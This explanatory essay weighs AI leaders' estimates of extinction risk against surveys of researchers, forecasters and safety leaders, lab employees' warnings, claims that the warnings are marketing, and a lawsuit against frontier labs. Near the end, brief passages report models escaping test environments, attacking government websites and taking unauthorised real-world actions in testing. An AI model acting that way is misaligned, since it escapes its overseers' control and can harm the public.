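Interviews suggest that the more important difference may be between frontier labs and everyone else. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one lab researcher said that leaders raised worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all. Lab staff also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs, so the labs may attract worried people as well as make people worried. Interviews can't show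 how common these views are, but they show why similar answers from industry and academia are weak evidence about the labs, since many people in industry work for companies that don't build frontier models.

### Forecasters and safety leaders

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast existential and catastrophic risks. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, described a four-stage process in which participants both deliberated and made forecasts.

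The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.4%. For a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of people within five years, the figures were 12% and 2%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*.

The superforecasters' low figures may largely reflect their view that AI would not transform the world soon. They gave a 3.75% chance that AI would produce economic growth of at least 15% in a year by 2070. Participants also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two standard tests. That error is a reason to give their extinction forecasts less weight, though people can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about its dangers.

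AI safety leaders gave much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people who lead work on AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question did not specify AI as the cause, so the figures may include some risk from other sources. People who think the risk is high are also more likely to work on it, so the survey is better evidence of opinion within that community than of expert opinion in general.

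Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed after discussing the evidence. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

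### Why the figures measure different things

| Who | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
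| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.4% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The figures differ most in the outcomes they cover. Amodei's phrase could include mass unemployment or a security disaster, neither of which has to involve extinction or permanent disempowerment. The researchers' question combines those last two outcomes. Grace says it's unclear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and suspects that the share is low because some respondents wrote about other disasters.

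The estimates also depend on the period they cover. Assuming rapid progress, the LEAP experts' median was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Amodei gave no end date, so it is unclear which of these to compare with his 25%.

Some estimates also depend on a condition. For example, someone might think there is an 80% chance that people will build AGI, and a 10% chance that it will cause extinction if they do. AGI then adds 0.8 × 10% = 8% to that person's overall estimate of extinction risk. They could honestly answer "10%" or "8%", depending on whether the question assumes that AGI is built. Legg's 2011 range was conditional in this way.

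Finally, a leader's figure is one person's opinion, while a survey produces a median or a mean, which can differ widely. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, but the 60% answer pulls the mean up to 15.2%. A leader who answered 15% would be close to the mean but more worried than four of the five researchers. The median is therefore the better guide to whether a leader is more worried than a typical researcher.

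### Can the survey answers be trusted?

In 2023, 85% of the people contacted did not take the survey, so the results could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to respond. A survey at Harvard shows how much it matters who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event on the subject a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The altered wording and more than two years of AI progress could explain part of the gap, but most of the audience had presumably come because the topic already interested them.

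Grace has a good reply to the criticism that worried people inflated the 2023 result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. More importantly, the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

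That doesn't rule out bias from sceptics refusing to take part, which would also make the results too high. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, and two of the 12 who replied wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve replies are far too few to show how common such refusals are.

Question wording may be a bigger problem than who responds. In an earlier experiment that Grace and colleagues discuss, some college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before estimating existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way.

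AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they are used to working with numbers. Grace also points out that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally round to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Still, a gap between 5% and 10% may not reflect a real difference of opinion when the two questions were worded differently.

The leaders' figures are no more rigorous than the researchers' survey answers, and a large survey at least shows how widely estimates vary. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has estimated the risk at 10 to 20%, said that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

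### Which comparisons still hold?

Amodei is probably more worried about extinction or permanent disempowerment than the typical AI researcher. The researchers' median estimate for those outcomes is 5%. Amodei's 25% may also include lesser disasters, but they would have to make up four-fifths of it for his estimate of extinction or disempowerment to be that low. That seems unlikely, because his essays treat loss of control as one of the central dangers.

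Amodei's 25% is closest to the estimates of people who work on AI safety. It equals the summit group's median and is slightly above the 20% from the worried experts in the adversarial collaboration. But both groups estimated only existential outcomes. If part of Amodei's 25% is for disasters that humanity could recover from, his estimate of existential risk is below the summit group's median and may be below the worried experts' figure too.

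The other four leaders' statements are hard to compare with the researchers' answers. The low end of Legg's range, 5%, matches the researchers' median, but he was estimating extinction within one year and has not published an updated figure. Altman and Suleyman have given no percentage, and Hassabis's "non-zero" is too vague to compare.

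## Do these leaders speak for the AI industry?

The five leaders speak for many of the people who build the most advanced AI, but not for the whole industry. At least one of the industry's best-known figures thinks the danger is much smaller. Nobody seems to have published a representative poll of lab employees.

The five are also connected to one another. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind together. Amodei read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts before OpenAI existed, and later worked at OpenAI before starting a rival. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

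None of the five leaders runs Meta or a Chinese lab. Their choice of career also makes them unusual. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology has little reason to fear that it will cause human extinction, or to found a company that aims to build AGI. The founders of such companies would therefore tend to be more worried than the rest of the industry even if the evidence of danger were poor.

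Some of the experts who support these leaders have professional ties to them. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". Chivers (2026) noted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. Christiano had also led OpenAI's alignment work, and he joined its board the same week he gave the warning.

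### Other industry figures

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI division, is the closest to Amodei. In 2023 he told Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). He has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, though it's unclear which outcome he meant. In September 2026 he and Altman gave "rare backing" to Amodei's call for a slowdown (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*). But Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman, so he is hardly an independent voice.

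Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the company AMI Labs, is much less worried. In September 2026, Axios reported that he considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This ranks the two risks without giving a probability for either. Someone who put the chance of nuclear holocaust at 10% could agree with LeCun and still give AI a 2% chance of ending in disaster, which most people would find alarming.

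Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, quarrelled publicly with Amodei in 2025. Huang and others were reported to have claimed that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. On a podcast that July, Amodei called this claim an "outrageous lie". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, also quoted Nvidia's complaint that Amodei was lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

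The quarrel was about Amodei's motives and the rules he wanted, so it is weak evidence of how likely Huang thought a disaster was. Nvidia also had money at stake, because Anthropic supported export controls on AI technology, and controls on chips limit where Nvidia can sell its products.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on 13 September 2026 that superintelligence must "help humanity" and stay under human control, and he also called for broader access to AI (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). Suleyman, who works for him, holds a similar position. Like the 2023 extinction statement, Nadella's conditions are compatible with almost any estimate of the risk.

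### What do lab employees think?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the leaders' public statements understate their concern. However, the posts published in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) name none of these executives, so readers must rely on his account.

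Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Fortune (2026) compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which a typical researcher put the chance of a disaster caused by losing control of AI at 10%. The numbers are similar, but Hubinger's claim is much more alarming because the survey's outcome included disasters short of extinction and had no ten-year limit. His estimate is also more precise than Amodei's 25%.

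Other employees agreed with Coxon to different degrees:

- Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
- Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers.
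- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his post and Wang's.

Former Google DeepMind researchers also voiced concern. Alex Turner, who left in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Bilal Chughtai, who left in July, warned on 14 September that time might be running out to prevent AI from killing everyone. Neither quit in response to Coxon's resignation, which came later. A third, Josh Engels, warned of serious harm within five years, a broader outcome than extinction (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*).

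Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, had been more cautious a month earlier. When *Fortune* asked her about the chance of extinction, she said "It's not zero", which matches Hassabis's "non-zero", and added that anything more would be a guess. She also thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

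These leaders chose to speak publicly, so their statements don't show how common their views are in the industry. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 100 of them fear extinction. If 20% of the worried researchers post about it and 1% of the others post to disagree, the public will see 20 worried posts and 9 unworried ones, so more than two-thirds of the posts will express a fear that a tenth of the researchers have.

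Many of the speakers, including Hubinger, Turner and Chughtai, also worked in AI safety, and people who fear AI are more likely to take such jobs. Chughtai has since joined BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people on AI, according to AFP's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026). Coxon's views are more useful for judging opinion in the wider industry, because his job was to make models more capable.

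Self-selection can also hide concern. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. An employee who says nothing may therefore be worried but afraid to speak.

The largest public count of concerned employees comes from a letter. Fortune reported that more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta, signed it in July 2026. It was probably the same statement for which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) listed 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous.

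The 1,134 signatures show that concern extends well beyond a few people who resigned, but we can't tell what share of employees is concerned without knowing how many could have signed. If 10,000 people were eligible, about 11% signed; if 50,000 were eligible, about 2% did. The signatures also don't show how likely each signer thinks a catastrophe is.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If so, the leaders' fears are probably real but stronger than those of ordinary staff. Senior people may be more concerned because they know more about unreleased models, or because the labs promote people who take the risk seriously. A poll that recorded each person's seniority and job could test Marks's claim.

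Outside the labs, extinction is rarely the main concern. In a survey reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry, with no difference between industry and academia. The rest could still think the risk is real, since they were asked only for their biggest worry.

### Are the warnings marketing?

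The speakers' motives matter because outsiders can't easily check the warnings and have to decide how far to trust the people giving them. Lab staff see models that the public has not seen, and VandeHei and Allen describe the warnings as vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies use the warnings to make their products sound powerful and so raise their valuations, and that they want regulation that would benefit them as the dominant firms. VandeHei and Allen, who report both charges, don't believe the fear is fake. They had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly scared. Those conversations are better evidence than a handful of public posts, although people who agree to talk to reporters are self-selected too.

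Hubinger's post made people suspicious because it came weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

Investors who read such a post might conclude that Anthropic's technology is extraordinarily powerful and pay more for its shares. Or they might pay less, because the head of its alignment science team says the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Defenders of the companies emphasise the second reaction and argue that a firm about to sell shares has reason to play the risk down. We can't infer a motive from the timing without knowing which effect is larger. Still, a post written as an advertisement probably wouldn't mention that the company has no such plan.

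Some employees have less to gain from hype than others. Coxon said he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer benefited from a higher valuation (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Coxon's claim is stronger evidence of sincerity because he gave up the shares. Neither case shows what motivates the executives, who own more and decide what the companies do.

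Some of the warnings are also older than the companies. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI existed, and Amodei co-wrote his safety paper years before he founded Anthropic, so neither man can have invented his concern to sell ChatGPT or Claude. But a sincere belief can become useful later, and we can't tell from the dates why the two men kept repeating their warnings once they had products to sell. This defence also doesn't apply to Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, who already ran DeepMind when they made the statements on record.

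#### Would regulation help the biggest companies?

In 2023 Altman suggested licensing models above a certain level of capability. Such a rule would apply first to companies like OpenAI and exempt most startups. But a newcomer trying to catch up would eventually need the same licence, usually with less money and fewer lawyers. Developers who publish their models for anyone to modify could struggle to meet conditions on how people use them. So Nvidia had a reasonable point about the possible effects of regulation, whatever Amodei's motives were.

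Altman later told Congress, in 2025, that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This doesn't fit a steady plan to use licences against competitors, but it also weakens the defence that he has consistently invited regulation. Amodei has asked for rules more consistently, and Anthropic pointed out in its dispute with Nvidia that the national transparency standard he wanted would also apply to Anthropic.

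OpenAI's response to a lawsuit from Florida raises the same question. The state sued over harm to ChatGPT users and later asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A company spokesperson said OpenAI wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". A company would want its rivals to follow the same rules whether it feared a race or merely wanted to avoid falling behind.

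#### The warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen announced the suit for the group in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The other three plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

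The nonprofits say the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, such as computer systems. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the complaint cites as evidence remarks by the companies' leaders, including Amodei and Musk, about AI's potential to destroy civilisation. It also describes models escaping test environments and attacking government websites.

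The suit shows that warnings can bring legal trouble, which is hard to explain if they are only advertising. It is weaker evidence that the leaders were sincere when they first spoke, because Amodei, for example, gave his 25% figure 14 months earlier and may not have expected anyone to use such remarks against him in court. Eighteen days after the nonprofits sued, he published another essay about the dangers of AI and asked for laws to limit its pace, which is stronger evidence of his sincerity.

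The legal risk from the leaders' warnings may also be small. Nobody knows yet whether the court will grant any part of the request or give much weight to their remarks. Meta is a defendant too, although none of its leaders had signed the 2023 extinction statement when the organisers published it, so saying less did not keep the company out of court. A company could also accept some legal risk if it expected its warnings to bring in more money than they cost.

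### If they fear AI, why do they build it?

In their complaint, the nonprofits object that AI companies treat their own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Coxon similarly called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not launch (The Washington Times, 2026). Both ask why people who think a technology could kill everyone continue to develop it.

The leaders' main reply is that if they stopped, less careful developers would carry on. Amodei argues that a careful company can also improve the others by starting a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems. He also has a reason to continue that doesn't depend on rivals, because he thinks delaying AI could lead to deaths. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years, and Amodei says this taught him how urgent it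 is to solve such problems.

A lab leader can believe, without contradiction, that AI is very dangerous and that their own company makes it less so. But pointing to rivals justifies a new company only if other developers are likely to continue anyway, the new company is safer than they are, and its entry does not make them much more reckless.

A made-up example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the existing labs would build superintelligence with a 30% risk of catastrophe. A new lab has a 25% chance of building it first, and would carry only a 10% risk if it did. If the other labs don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to (0.75 × 30%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 25%. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and raises their risk to 38%, the overall risk becomes (0.75 × 38%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 31%, slightly higher than if the new lab had not joined.

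There is some evidence for a race to the top. Amodei says that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a company will use as its models become more capable. Google DeepMind now has a similar document, as Amodei hoped, and updated it twice in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. However, DeepMind might have written one without Anthropic's example.

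The evidence that competition has increased the danger is at least as strong. Amodei says he left OpenAI because he doubted the sincerity of leaders at rival companies, and his departure added another competitor at the frontier. The leaders of each lab can believe that the others are less trustworthy, so all of them can justify continuing to race. Fortune reported that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have taken unauthorised actions in the real world during internal testing, which is the kind of problem Anthropic warns about. Being safer than a rival is also not enough if, as Hubinger says, Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

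The argument also leaves out the people who bear the risk. Axios compared a 10% estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers could refuse to fly, but nobody can opt out of human extinction. The leaders could answer that everyone already faces the risk if other companies are going to build AI anyway. That might justify trying to make AI safer, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

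The reply is weakest against proposals for companies to slow down together. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to its rivals, but an agreement covering those rivals would remove much of that problem. Amodei partly accepted this point when he proposed common limits in September 2026. Coxon thought that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more realistic, but that the United States was not on track to prevent a global race.
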